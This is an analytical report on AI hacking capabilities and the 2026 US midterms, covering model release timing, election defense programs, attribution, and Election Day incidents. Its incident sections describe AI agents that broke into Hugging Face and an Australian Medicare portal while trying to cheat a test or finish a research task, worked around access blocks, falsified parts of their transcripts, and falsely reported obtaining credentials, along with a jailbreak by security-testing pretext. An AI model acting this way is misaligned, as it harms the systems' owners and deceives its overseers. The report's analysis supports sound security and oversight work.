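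A mistake in the network's setup made the task easier by exposing internal services that the models should have had to break into other machines to find. The safeguards were off, some of the usual Windows protections were missing, and no security team was watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Irregular's tests suggest that a security team would have a good chance of catching Astra. Although Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, it scored 52 percent on tasks that required avoiding detection, almost the same as Sol's 51 percent.

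AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, four weeks after the election, but the model they cover had been on general release since September. For the two months before the vote, the public had access to a model that could probably take over a network better protected than those of many counties, with only its safeguards to prevent this. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Georgia had gone more than three years without installing its corrected voting software.

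### Free access for election defenders

Months before Astra's release, OpenAI offered security tools to voting-system manufacturers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission. The offer included Codex Security, which looks for flaws in code and helps fix them, and access to more capable models for verified defenders. OpenAI also arranged to brief state officials through their national associations. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) described these plans in June and noted that Anthropic had announced no security effort specifically for elections.

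On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI reported that it had offered state election authorities and the manufacturers free special access to its models for cyber defense. It said it was also working with other election vendors but did not name them. The update, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), does not specify whether the offer included Astra.

There is no public evidence that the offer made any election system safer. OpenAI has not named any manufacturer or state that accepted it, or reported any flaw that one of them found or fixed. Some may have accepted without announcing it, since a vendor has good reason not to publicize weaknesses in its product just before an election. If so, voters and other states cannot judge whether the program worked.

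State election authorities had more to gain from early access than manufacturers did, but OpenAI did not report offering it to them until October. Manufacturers had heard about the offer by June, but certifying a fix can take them months, as it did with Georgia's software. A state can repair its own registration website much faster, as Illinois did in 2016. OpenAI did not mention any offer to county offices, which have fewer security staff.

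### The companies' election centers

OpenAI and Anthropic both set up teams to watch for misuse of their models during the election. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Election Operations Center opened in the last week of October and was to stay open until officials had counted all the votes. Myers's *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* describes a team of more than a dozen people in San Francisco working around the clock with a second group in Washington. Anthropic had analysts in San Francisco, New York and Washington.

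Myers lists cyberattacks among the threats, but most of the work the two companies have described concerns false content. OpenAI's staff review requests that automated systems have flagged as attempts to create misleading text or images about the election, and they warn social media companies about campaigns intended for their sites. Just before the vote, OpenAI had not disclosed any operation aimed specifically at the midterms.

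In a one-week study of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found that about 0.002 percent broke its election rules, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic abrieron sus primeras salas de crisis* (2026). That is about five conversations, which is too few to show a trend, and the count excludes misuse that Anthropic failed to recognize. Outside testers had found that Claude refused a single harmful request but could miss a campaign split into many innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic added classifiers for such cases. The same weakness would matter for hacking, where most individual steps look like ordinary technical work.

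These centers can close an account quickly and may hold records that help investigators later, but they can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

### Whether to wait until after the vote

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed delaying Astra until after the midterms. Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March about AI and the elections, but Bernard describes the letter's recommendations as measures against deceptive content. The arguments below about election timing therefore have no known advocates in this case, apart from OpenAI's general argument about defenders.

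One reason to wait until after the election is that election offices had little time for repairs. A state attacked soon after Astra's release could have restored its registration system by 3 November if it worked as fast as Illinois had in 2016, but a flaw in certified voting equipment would probably have remained. The other reason is that a lost day of voting is much harder to make up than a lost day of business, since a voter who leaves a long line on Election Day may lose the chance to vote. Compared with these risks, a 61-day wait looks like a small burden, at least for everyone except OpenAI and its customers.

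OpenAI argued on 7 August that capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. This is a good reason to give defenders the model, but that doesn't require a public release, as Anthropic showed with Project Glasswing. Defenders could also use GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 90 percent of the proof-of-concept tasks with Daybreak Blue, almost as many as Astra. Astra is better at finding difficult flaws, as Irregular's results show, but this advantage was less useful in October, when there was little time to repair voting equipment.

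Rivals might also have released similar models even if OpenAI had delayed Astra. If open-weight models trailed Astra by the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier models, an equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027, well after the vote. A closed rival with weaker safeguards was a more serious possibility. If one had appeared in September, the delay would have cost OpenAI sales and protected almost nobody.

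A general rule against releasing models shortly before elections would be hard to follow, because some country nearly always has an election coming up. OpenAI was preparing election information for Brazil as well as the United States that autumn. If a company released nothing in the 61 days before each of six national elections spread evenly over a year, it could never release anything. It could apply the rule only to the largest elections, but would then have to explain why American voters deserved protection that others did not get. Limiting the delay to users in the voting country would not help, since an attacker can work from anywhere.

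The case for delaying the whole model depends on the safeguards failing. If they worked, the public version gave attackers little help, and OpenAI was already withholding the most dangerous functions from most users. There is no public sign that they failed in a way that affected the election. The case for helping election offices earlier is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the safeguards failed. OpenAI suspected on 7 August that Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold. If it had offered state election authorities free access to its existing defensive models that day, they would have had 88 days before the election to look for flaws in their websites.

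## The Hugging Face attack: finding out who or what was responsible

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with what tools and on whose behalf. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For a week after the break-in ended, neither Hugging Face nor the company running the agents knew who was responsible. The attack had nothing to do with elections, but it is a useful example of how investigators identify an AI attacker and how long that takes, because both companies later published detailed accounts.

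### How two companies found they had the same case

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected them. Staff shut them out, fixed the flaws the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model the agents ran on. It said the model could have been either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions.

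Neither was right, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its own data.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack partly by luck. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents in later test runs had taken control of internal machines. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff examined an account on an outside storage service that agents had been using without permission, and found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among the files. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of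 the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already canceled credentials that OpenAI found, because its attacker had used them.

Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have proved little, since OpenAI could have been another victim or someone could have planted the name. The credentials were much stronger evidence because the two companies had found them separately, Hugging Face among the data its attacker had stolen and OpenAI among its own agents' files. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. This admission is more credible than an accusation would have been, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to make it.

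OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier, but its staff misjudged a warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its own log of the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much like a request for help with an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what it says would usually have taken days. A state election office that planned to use a commercial model after a breach could face the same refusals a week before certification, unless it had arranged special access beforehand.

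### Computers, model, orders and intent

An investigator has to find out which computers the attacker used, which model it ran, who directed it and whether anyone intended the result. Each question requires different evidence, held by different people.

| Question | Answer in the Hugging Face case | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which computers? | OpenAI's test machines, working through outside accounts and a hijacked program | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
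| Which model? | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some work by GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| Who directed it? | No person ordered the attack, and agents assigned work to one another | OpenAI, with a partial outside review |
| Did anyone intend it? | OpenAI did not, while the agents were trying to cheat on a test | OpenAI, with a partial outside review |

The first question, who or what was responsible, is the easiest to get wrong. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a program that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used credentials that Hugging Face customers had accidentally exposed online. An investigator who traced the attack no further would have suspected people who had at most exposed a password by accident.

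Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked program. Its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions, beginning on 9 July with preparations outside Hugging Face's own systems. A victim can therefore know almost everything an attacker did and still be unable to identify the model.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can investigate better because it can record the model's inputs and outputs, link them to an account or a test, and search for a command that the victim saw. OpenAI used its records to work out which of two models had carried out which steps, but its account still changed. On 21 July, it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it explained that the second was a research prototype it had never planned to release. On 26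 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified that prototype as the main driver of the attack and described it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Dubach rightly argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revisions like these are not a failure if the companies date them, because readers can then see what each company knew and when. After a close election, though, each revision would also give someone a reason to claim that the first account was a lie.

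Nobody holds such records for an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. Investigators might still seize the attacker's computer or, as Hugging Face did, recover files from a machine the attacker used. Otherwise they may never identify the model.

This also skews what is known about AI in past attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that state-associated groups are using AI tools to assist in cyber operations, citing security analyses by AI companies. Those companies mostly see their own users, so attackers who chose open-weight models are probably undercounted, and these may include the more careful attackers.

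### An attack without an order

OpenAI's staff started a test in which AI agents had to exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the attack happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not intended them to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

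One agent had sent out hundreds of assignments, mostly for projects to cheat the test. The researchers sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 had received work traceable to it. This agent was therefore something like the operation's commander, but an investigator looking for the person in charge would have found an engineer who had started a routine test.

The reviewers depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, and the reviewers had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. These limits hardly affect the finding that OpenAI's agents were responsible, which Hugging Face's evidence independently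 supports, but they matter more for the question of motive. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The accounts differed on the agents' motive. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and OpenAI agreed in its July statement. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. If investigators who had the agents' written reasoning could disagree about the motive, an election office with only its own server logs would have little chance of identifying it correctly.

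Investigators normally infer a good deal from motive, asking who would want the stolen material and who gains from the damage. The private test files taken from Hugging Face might have suggested a dishonest competitor. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare election turnout across counties, and the agent breaks into a state's registration database to get the figures. If the state discovered in October that an intruder had copied voter records, a foreign government would be the obvious suspect, and the real explanation would sound like an excuse.

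The 2016 breach in Illinois shows how this could confuse an investigation. The intruders could have changed voter records, but they copied some and then stopped, and federal officials could not explain why. An AI agent with a narrow task might leave that pattern. No such agents existed in 2016, so this possibility doesn't weaken the case against Russia, but investigators who found the same evidence in 2026 would have to rule out one more innocent-sounding explanation.

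The law is also hard to apply when nobody ordered the specific attack. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) ask when a civilian who uses AI for hacking in wartime counts as taking a direct part in the fighting. The existing test works if the person writes an attack with a model's help or approves each step that an agent proposes. It fails when the person sets a goal and leaves the agent to pursue it, because the test requires human decisions close to the harm and the agent made those decisions. Legally, the person then looks more like a weapons manufacturer than someone who fires the weapons.

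Saito and colleagues think the law needs a record of how much the person specified at the start, and they find that current AI governance tools do not provide one. Their argument is about armed conflict, so it does not settle how a court should treat election hacking in peacetime, but a prosecutor would want the same record. An AI told to "find the turnout figures" could carry out the same break-in as one told to "get into the county's network", but only the second instruction is an order to commit a crime.

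Schneier, a security researcher, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control. The comparison doesn't help his argument much. The appeals court in Morris's case required proof only that he meant to access the computers without authorization, not that he meant to cause damage, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended even unauthorized access. Schneier's stronger point is that the attack would have become an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. Beijing might have given the same explanation as OpenAI, and few people in Washington would have believed it.

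### How long attribution takes

OpenAI identified its agents as responsible nine days after they first entered Hugging Face's systems, and it told the public a day later. Finding out who was responsible took much longer in other cases, for different reasons.

In the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, nobody was looking for a culprit because nobody had noticed the break-in, which the government's monitoring missed. Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held totals rather than patients' records, and that the agent had worked around access blocks.

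Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency's address for tips from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

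The government waited 83 days for a first notice. (The count is 84 if the break-in is given its American date, 18 June, and the email its Australian date.) OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days without telling the government. Anyone who found the right log entry could identify the model and its assigned task, so better forensic science would not have shortened the second period. On the same timetable, a state whose registration portal was entered by an agent after 12 August 2026 would still not have known about it on election day.

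Anthropic's 2025 case involved a deliberate attack. The company noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, in mid-September, and on 13 November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used the tool to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions in each campaign. The operators got the model to do this by telling it that they were testing defenses for a security firm.

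Anthropic could answer the question about the model from its own logs. It also expressed high confidence in the link to the Chinese state, but published very little of the evidence for it. Outsiders largely had to take the company's word, and a losing candidate could refuse to do that if a similar claim were made about an election.

The US government's attribution in 2016 took the longest. The Democratic National Committee's security firm blamed Russian intelligence on 14 June, the day the breach became public. The government waited until 7 October, 32 days before the election, to state that Russia had directed the theft of emails from American political organizations. It waited partly because Obama administration officials worried that an announcement would look like an attempt to help the Democratic candidate.

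The October statement was more cautious about the states' election systems. It said that much of the scanning and probing had come from servers operated by a Russian company, but that the government could not yet attribute it to the Russian state. An indictment in July 2018 accused Russian military officers of hacking a state election board, widely understood to be the one in Illinois, which had found the intruders two years earlier.

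The table shows when each finding would have come if its delay had started on election day in 2026. The delays are not strictly comparable, because each was measured from the first useful date in its own case.

| Case | Delay measured | Length | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First entry to public admission | 10 days | 13 November 2026 |
| Hugging Face | First entry to detailed reports | 46 days | 19 December 2026 |
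| Claude Code espionage | Detection to public report | About 2 months | Early January 2027 |
| Medicare portal | Break-in to notice to the government | 83 days | 25 January 2027 |
| Russia in 2016 | First public report to government statement | 115 days | 26 February 2027 |

State certification deadlines ran from 5 November to 15 December, and new terms in the House of Representatives begin on 3 January. Only the first admission in the Hugging Face case came fast enough to have reached most states before they certified their results, and it depended on a developer discovering its own fault and admitting it. An attacker who used an open-weight model and did not want to confess would have been harder to find in ten days.

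### False flags and false claims about AI

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make someone else look responsible. In 2016, a day after the breach of the Democratic National Committee became public, a supposed lone hacker from Romania called Guccifer 2.0 claimed credit. US prosecutors later attributed the persona to Russian military officers. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code resembling a North Korean group's, but the US government eventually charged Russian officers with that attack as well.

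Attribution can also be fast. In October 2020, voters in several states received threatening emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. US officials publicly blamed Iran about a day after the emails became known. Reuters reported that mistakes in a video accompanying the emails had exposed technical details of the senders' work. The speed was encouraging, but it was due in large part to the senders' carelessness.

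AI models probably make false flags easier. A model can write notes in fluent Russian or Persian, imitate a known group's habits and work during that group's usual hours. An attacker could also use a commercial model through a stolen account, so that the developer's logs pointed to the account's owner. Developer logs are good evidence of which model an attacker used, but much weaker evidence of who the attacker was.

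The evidence in the Hugging Face case would have been unusually hard to fake. A forger would have needed to plant the same credentials in two companies' systems, along with a long trail of agent messages inside OpenAI. Election officials can seek similarly matching evidence by preserving their own logs and asking developers to search for specific commands, times and addresses, preferably before either side publishes its findings.

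Someone could also deceive people by blaming an AI for something a person did. A government caught in a state's voter database could claim that one of its AI agents had strayed from an ordinary research task. An election worker who deleted records could blame an AI agent too, and a losing candidate could claim that an AI changed the totals and left no trace. Real incidents, such as the Medicare agent straying from an ordinary research task, have made all of these stories more plausible than they were a year earlier.

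Developers can confirm a claim that an AI agent acted alone if their logs match the attack, but they can rarely disprove it. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all searched their records and found nothing, an open-weight model could still have been responsible. The person making the claim should therefore have to produce evidence, such as the agent's instructions and its record of what it did. OpenAI could produce both. Someone who has kept no record of what the agent did is much less credible.

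Attackers may also claim successes that they wrongly believe are real. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes told the 2025 spies that it had obtained working credentials when it hadn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery. A hacker who relied on such a report could mistakenly announce that they had breached a county's voting system.

### Confirming the result without a suspect

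Election officials can reasonably reply to much of this that they don't need to know who attacked them to know who won. If the paper ballots are intact, a recount or an audit gives the same result whether the attacker was a foreign government, a teenager or an AI agent acting without orders, so a state can certify on time without identifying the attacker.

Hugging Face's response supports this view. By 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, it had removed the intruder, closed the flaws, canceled the stolen credentials and checked its published software for tampering. The same order would suit a state with a breached voter registration database.

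The reply is weaker where no untouched record exists, as when voters gave up on a long line. But naming the attacker wouldn't help there either, because a court asked to order a new vote would need evidence of how many voters lost their chance to vote, and where.

Knowing who or what is responsible does help to stop an ongoing attack. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's internal systems on 19 July, six days after they had left Hugging Face, and only OpenAI could switch them off. Other possible victims also need a warning, but that usually requires only identifying the computers used in the attack, for example from the internet addresses that the FBI circulated after the Illinois breach.

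Before certification, officials mainly need to know what the intruder touched and which computers the attack came from. Identifying the model, the person behind it and that person's intentions can take months, but a correct count doesn't depend on the answers. Voters will still ask on the first evening who did it, and whether they accept "we don't know yet" will depend heavily on who says it.

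## The midterms of 3 November 2026: what happened and who was believed

In 2024, CISA ran a war room with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours, so a reporter who heard a rumor of hacked voting machines on election night could check it with the agency. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from the day before the 2026 vote that the agency would be largely absent. On Election Day, CISA canceled its planned press briefing. It had held such calls in every presidential and midterm election since 2017, according to Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy* (2026).

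### The federal retreat

The retreat began in February 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, paused the agency's election work. It also stopped funding the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), through which election offices warned each other about attacks. Scott Shackelford of Indiana University wrote in Salon (2026) that, according to a White House spokesperson, the center's work no longer served the department's priorities. In September 2026, two Democrats in Congress demanded that the administration restore the funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026).

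ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* reports that CISA lost more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff. By the state elections of November 2025, it had given up its Election Day situation room. O'Neill's *U.S. elections face security test as DHS cuts local cyber support* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the agency had also barred its remaining election staff from contacting state officials.

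It was also unclear whether the military's election unit was operating. The National Security Agency and US Cyber Command jointly run the Election Security Group, whose forerunner reportedly cut off a Russian propaganda operation's internet access around the 2018 midterms. On 28 April 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both organizations, told senators he didn't know whether the group had been set up. Shackelford had found no public sign of the group by mid-May.

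The group may still have formed. Shackelford mentions a report of plans to revive it, and 72news.ru's *Секретный брифинг об угрозах выборам в США сорвался из-за сбоя видеосвязи* (2026), a weak source, mentions a Pentagon order in September to counter foreign interference. But much of the group's work is classified, so even if it protected the election, it could have done little to reassure voters.

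In July the administration announced that it would rebuild CISA's election work. *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) reports that in the same month a CISA official told congressional staff the agency had lost too many people to provide its normal help. The agency's security plan, promised for mid-August, came out on 24 September.

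On 15 October, federal officials tried to give election officials their first classified briefing on foreign threats since the 2024 election, but the video link failed. They had sent the invitations two days earlier. Khaberni's *سي إن إن* (2026), which relays CNN's report, describes the briefing as postponed.

The administration rejects the charge of neglect. A White House spokesperson told ProPublica that President Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections, and the department wrote in the September plan that it had "consistently supported" CISA's services to election officials. On Election Day a CISA spokesman said the agency had the experts and tools to deal with cyber threats and was stronger than ever.

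The claim of consistent support is hard to believe. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA's practice exercises and simulated break-ins were unavailable before the midterms, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026). A weaker version of the claim is true, because West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said that some of CISA's help had never stopped. (His office had also hired one of the agency's departing election advisers.)

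State officials told Sneed and colleagues they were confident they had filled most of the gaps with private contractors, their own exercises and a paid replacement for the sharing network. They had not been able to replace the federal government's nationwide view of threats.

### Election Day

More than 61 million people voted early, and tens of millions more voted on 3 November without widespread disruption. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) describes familiar problems such as late openings, long lines and faulty equipment. Floods in Florida and the Southwest forced officials to move some polling places.

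One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, as well as five spikes in traffic to the web page that shows voters where to drop off their ballots. The spikes may have come from attacks or from voters looking for a drop box. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, an hour and a half before polls closed in Oregon.

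A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). John Cohen of the Center for Internet Security told CBN News that there were more than 100 such threats on Election Day in 2024.

Reporters for the New York Times and Politico found no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered ballot counts, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Later audits in Georgia support this finding for that state.

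A more disruptive incident had occurred a week earlier, although it didn't involve voting. Late on 26 October the Federal Election Commission, which collects reports on campaign spending, shut down its public web services. One of its officers told campaign compliance firms that a "bad actor" was trying to break in, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Targeted Fec Website, Officer Says, Disrupting Spending Filings*. The filing system stayed offline for nearly 41 hours, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Don't Be Surprised If Election Night Gets Glitchy* (bensviewpoint, 2026).

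During the outage, political groups couldn't file the reports that show who is spending on which races in the last days of a campaign. So even if the attacker never got in, the defenders' response kept information from voters. CISA referred questions to the commission, which declined to say more.

### Westchester's rejected ballots

Ballot scanners across Westchester County, just north of New York City, stopped accepting ballots when polls opened at 6 a.m. The county executive, Ken Jenkins, said that afternoon that scanners at 332 polling places had been unable to read up to 250,000 ballots, according to RedState's *Election Day Fiasco in NY Battleground Gets Worse* (2026). The county covers much of a closely contested House district, where Republican Mike Lawler was defending his seat against Democrat Cait Conley.

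The state elections board attributed the problem to a late change to the ballot. County staff had already prepared and tested the Election Day scanners when a contest changed in one municipality, which a local reporter identified as the village of Ardsley. The change required new programming, which staff installed on the early voting scanners and on Ardsley's Election Day scanners. They left the old version on the other Election Day scanners, which could not recognize the new ballots. The Croton Chronicle's *Westchester County voting problems traced to programming issue, state officials say* (2026) includes the board's full statement.

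Westchester's scanners rejected ballots, whereas the scanner in Candler County, Georgia, had miscounted them in May. Westchester's failure disrupted far more people but put the result at less risk, because everyone could see it and the paper ballots could still be counted.

Voters filled in their ballots as usual and put them in orange emergency bags, which officials from both parties controlled. Republicans and Democrats jointly asked a court to have the ballots counted at the county's election office. Police guarded the ballots overnight, and counting was due to begin at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, according to CBS News' *Ballots in Westchester County to be counted after scanner issue*.

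The official explanation changed several times during the day. FOX 5 NY's *Westchester County ballot scanners down due to issue with paper ballots* reports that the county elections board first blamed the thickness of the paper, then withdrew that explanation and referred only to an issue with the ballots. Jenkins said officials had worried about tampering before they decided the fault was in the printing, according to Scripps News' *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*. The state board then said it had identified no problem with the paper and blamed the programming.

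These look like honest mistakes, since a correctly printed ballot can seem misprinted if the scanner is programmed incorrectly. But by evening, anyone who suspected fraud could point to several conflicting official accounts.

Some people had already alleged fraud. Claudia Tenney, a Republican member of Congress from New York, wrote that the state's Democrats would do anything to cheat. The conservative activist Scott Presler claimed that Westchester officials were trying to steal the election. Wilson points out in *Programming error caused glitch in Westchester voting machines* that the theory makes little sense, because Conley needed a large lead in Westchester to win. In 2024 Lawler won the district's other three counties by 42,000 votes and lost Westchester by about 18,000. If the fault drove voters away, the Democrat would have lost the most votes.

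Wilson's argument counters the claim that Democrats broke the scanners to keep people from voting, but not a claim that someone planned to add or swap ballots before the central count. The safeguards against such tampering were the joint control of the bags, the police guard and the observers from both parties.

The candidates' responses were probably the most persuasive. Less than 90 minutes after the polls opened, Lawler wrote that nobody knew the exact cause yet, but that officials would count every ballot and people should not leave without voting. Conley also urged people to vote, according to CBS News' *Election ballot scanners down at most Westchester County, New York polling sites*. Lawler was the supposed victim of the fraud, so he had the most to gain from supporting the claims. He couldn't keep his promise that officials would finish the count that night, because the county planned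 to use ten machines, and even at 2,000 ballots an hour each, 250,000 ballots would take twelve and a half hours.

It is unknown how many voters believed the candidates and officials. One voter told CBS News that the instructions were clear and she had simply followed them. A reader who commented on the Chronicle's article had seen the state's full explanation but was still deeply worried about voter suppression. The Chronicle disagreed with election access advocates who thought press questions about the cause would encourage conspiracy theories. It thought silence encourages them more, which seems right here, since the claims of fraud began before officials had a correct explanation.

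Both parties had people watching the ballots, so Lawler and Conley could vouch for them. If hackers had caused the failure, neither candidate could have told voters what the hackers had accessed. Finding out would have required technical investigators whom both parties trusted, and CISA was much less able to provide them than in 2024.

### Officials with a stake in the result

The best-known critics of CISA's retreat are Democratic secretaries of state, and some of them also want federal money. Arizona's Adrian Fontes is one of the most outspoken. His office's report, *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), asks for $2 million immediately and $30 million over three years. That request is a reason to check his claims, but the main complaint doesn't depend on him, because a CISA official had admitted the staff shortage.

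Federal officials had a more serious credibility problem. Two former officials told ProPublica that in 2025, political appointees at Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the flaws to them without warning the manufacturer. The appointees wanted to pass the findings to the White House. One of the former officials feared that the White House would save the findings and use them to reject an election result it disliked. CISA's staff replied that the request was impossible, and the appointees eventually dropped it.

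The administration later declassified sensitive material that states had given to CISA, and some state officials stopped sharing information with the agency. The administration also threatened to arrest election officials who let noncitizens vote. Votebeat's *I don't trust you* (2026) reports that Fontes told CISA's leaders on a call in August that he didn't trust them. Many state officials would therefore have trusted a CISA briefing on election night less than they would have in 2024.

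On election night, as it became clear that Republicans would lose both houses of Congress, Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. This mattered more than reassurance from the winners because it came from the losing side. But on the same day his homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that the department would search data from the midterms for illegal votes.

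Some Republicans had accused Fontes of hiding an attack. On 23 June 2025, soon after the United States bombed Iran, a hacker broke into Arizona's online candidate portal and began replacing candidates' photographs on old election results pages with a picture of Ayatollah Khomeini. The voter registration database and the election results were on other servers. State investigators had "moderate confidence" that Iran or its affiliates were responsible, based on the image, the timing and the attacker's persistence. Someone who wanted to frame Iran could have chosen the same image and date, so moderate confidence seems about right.

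Accounts of what Arizona told CISA differ.

| Who | Account |
|---|---|
| Fontes, July 2025 | He chose not to report the breach to CISA immediately, because the administration had politicized and weakened the agency |
| Arizona Department of Homeland Security | It gave CISA some technical data without naming the office that the hacker had attacked |
| US Department of Homeland Security | The state asked for help in late June, and CISA provided it |
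| Fontes's office, August 2026 | It made sure that the US department was notified |

Arizona's homeland security department gave the most specific account, and the one that fits best with the others. Votebeat's *Hackers who breached Arizona election website aimed at other targets, too* (2025) includes that account and reports that the department informed the FBI. CyberScoop's *After website hack, Arizona election officials unload on Trump's CISA* gives the federal version, and its reporter had understood that Arizona left CISA out entirely.

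Fontes's office at first withheld news of the breach from CISA. CISA got some technical details early from elsewhere in the state government, but it didn't learn which office the hacker had entered. Fontes's office left its delay in telling CISA out of its 2026 report. A Republican legislator's complaint, described in the Arizona Daily Independent's *Complaint Filed Against Secretary of State Fontes*, overstates the failure by accusing Fontes of never reporting the attack to the federal government.

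The delay could have harmed other states, because the same internet addresses had appeared in attempted attacks elsewhere. Arizona learned of those attempts by talking to other states' election security staff through the National Association of Secretaries of State. A federal agency that received every report could have made the connection without relying on states to contact one another.

### AI companies and the attorney general

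If hackers had used an AI model in the midterms, its developer might have been the only organization able to confirm it. But AI companies have reasons to make their models sound powerful. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about advanced AI while preparing to sell shares to the public. An analyst told AP that the warnings presented the two companies as the safest bet for investors and could keep smaller competitors out. The companies planned to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, the US government's testing center, noted that they were not asking for more oversight from the center.

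Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the calls for regulation, because OpenAI gave something up by pausing. UK AISI had also tested the models independently, so the evidence for the companies' claims about hacking doesn't come only from the companies.

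A company that gains commercially from calling its model dangerous in general doesn't gain from announcing that a customer used it to attack a county election office. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told AP that talk of threats to human existence draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Companies' reports that they have seen little election misuse therefore deserve at least as much skepticism as their warnings.

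In mid-September, Attorney General Todd Blanche dismissed the warnings, saying that Democratic senators had suddenly begun to talk about the risks of AI and that the timing proved they were only trying to influence the midterms (Deutschlandfunk, 2026).

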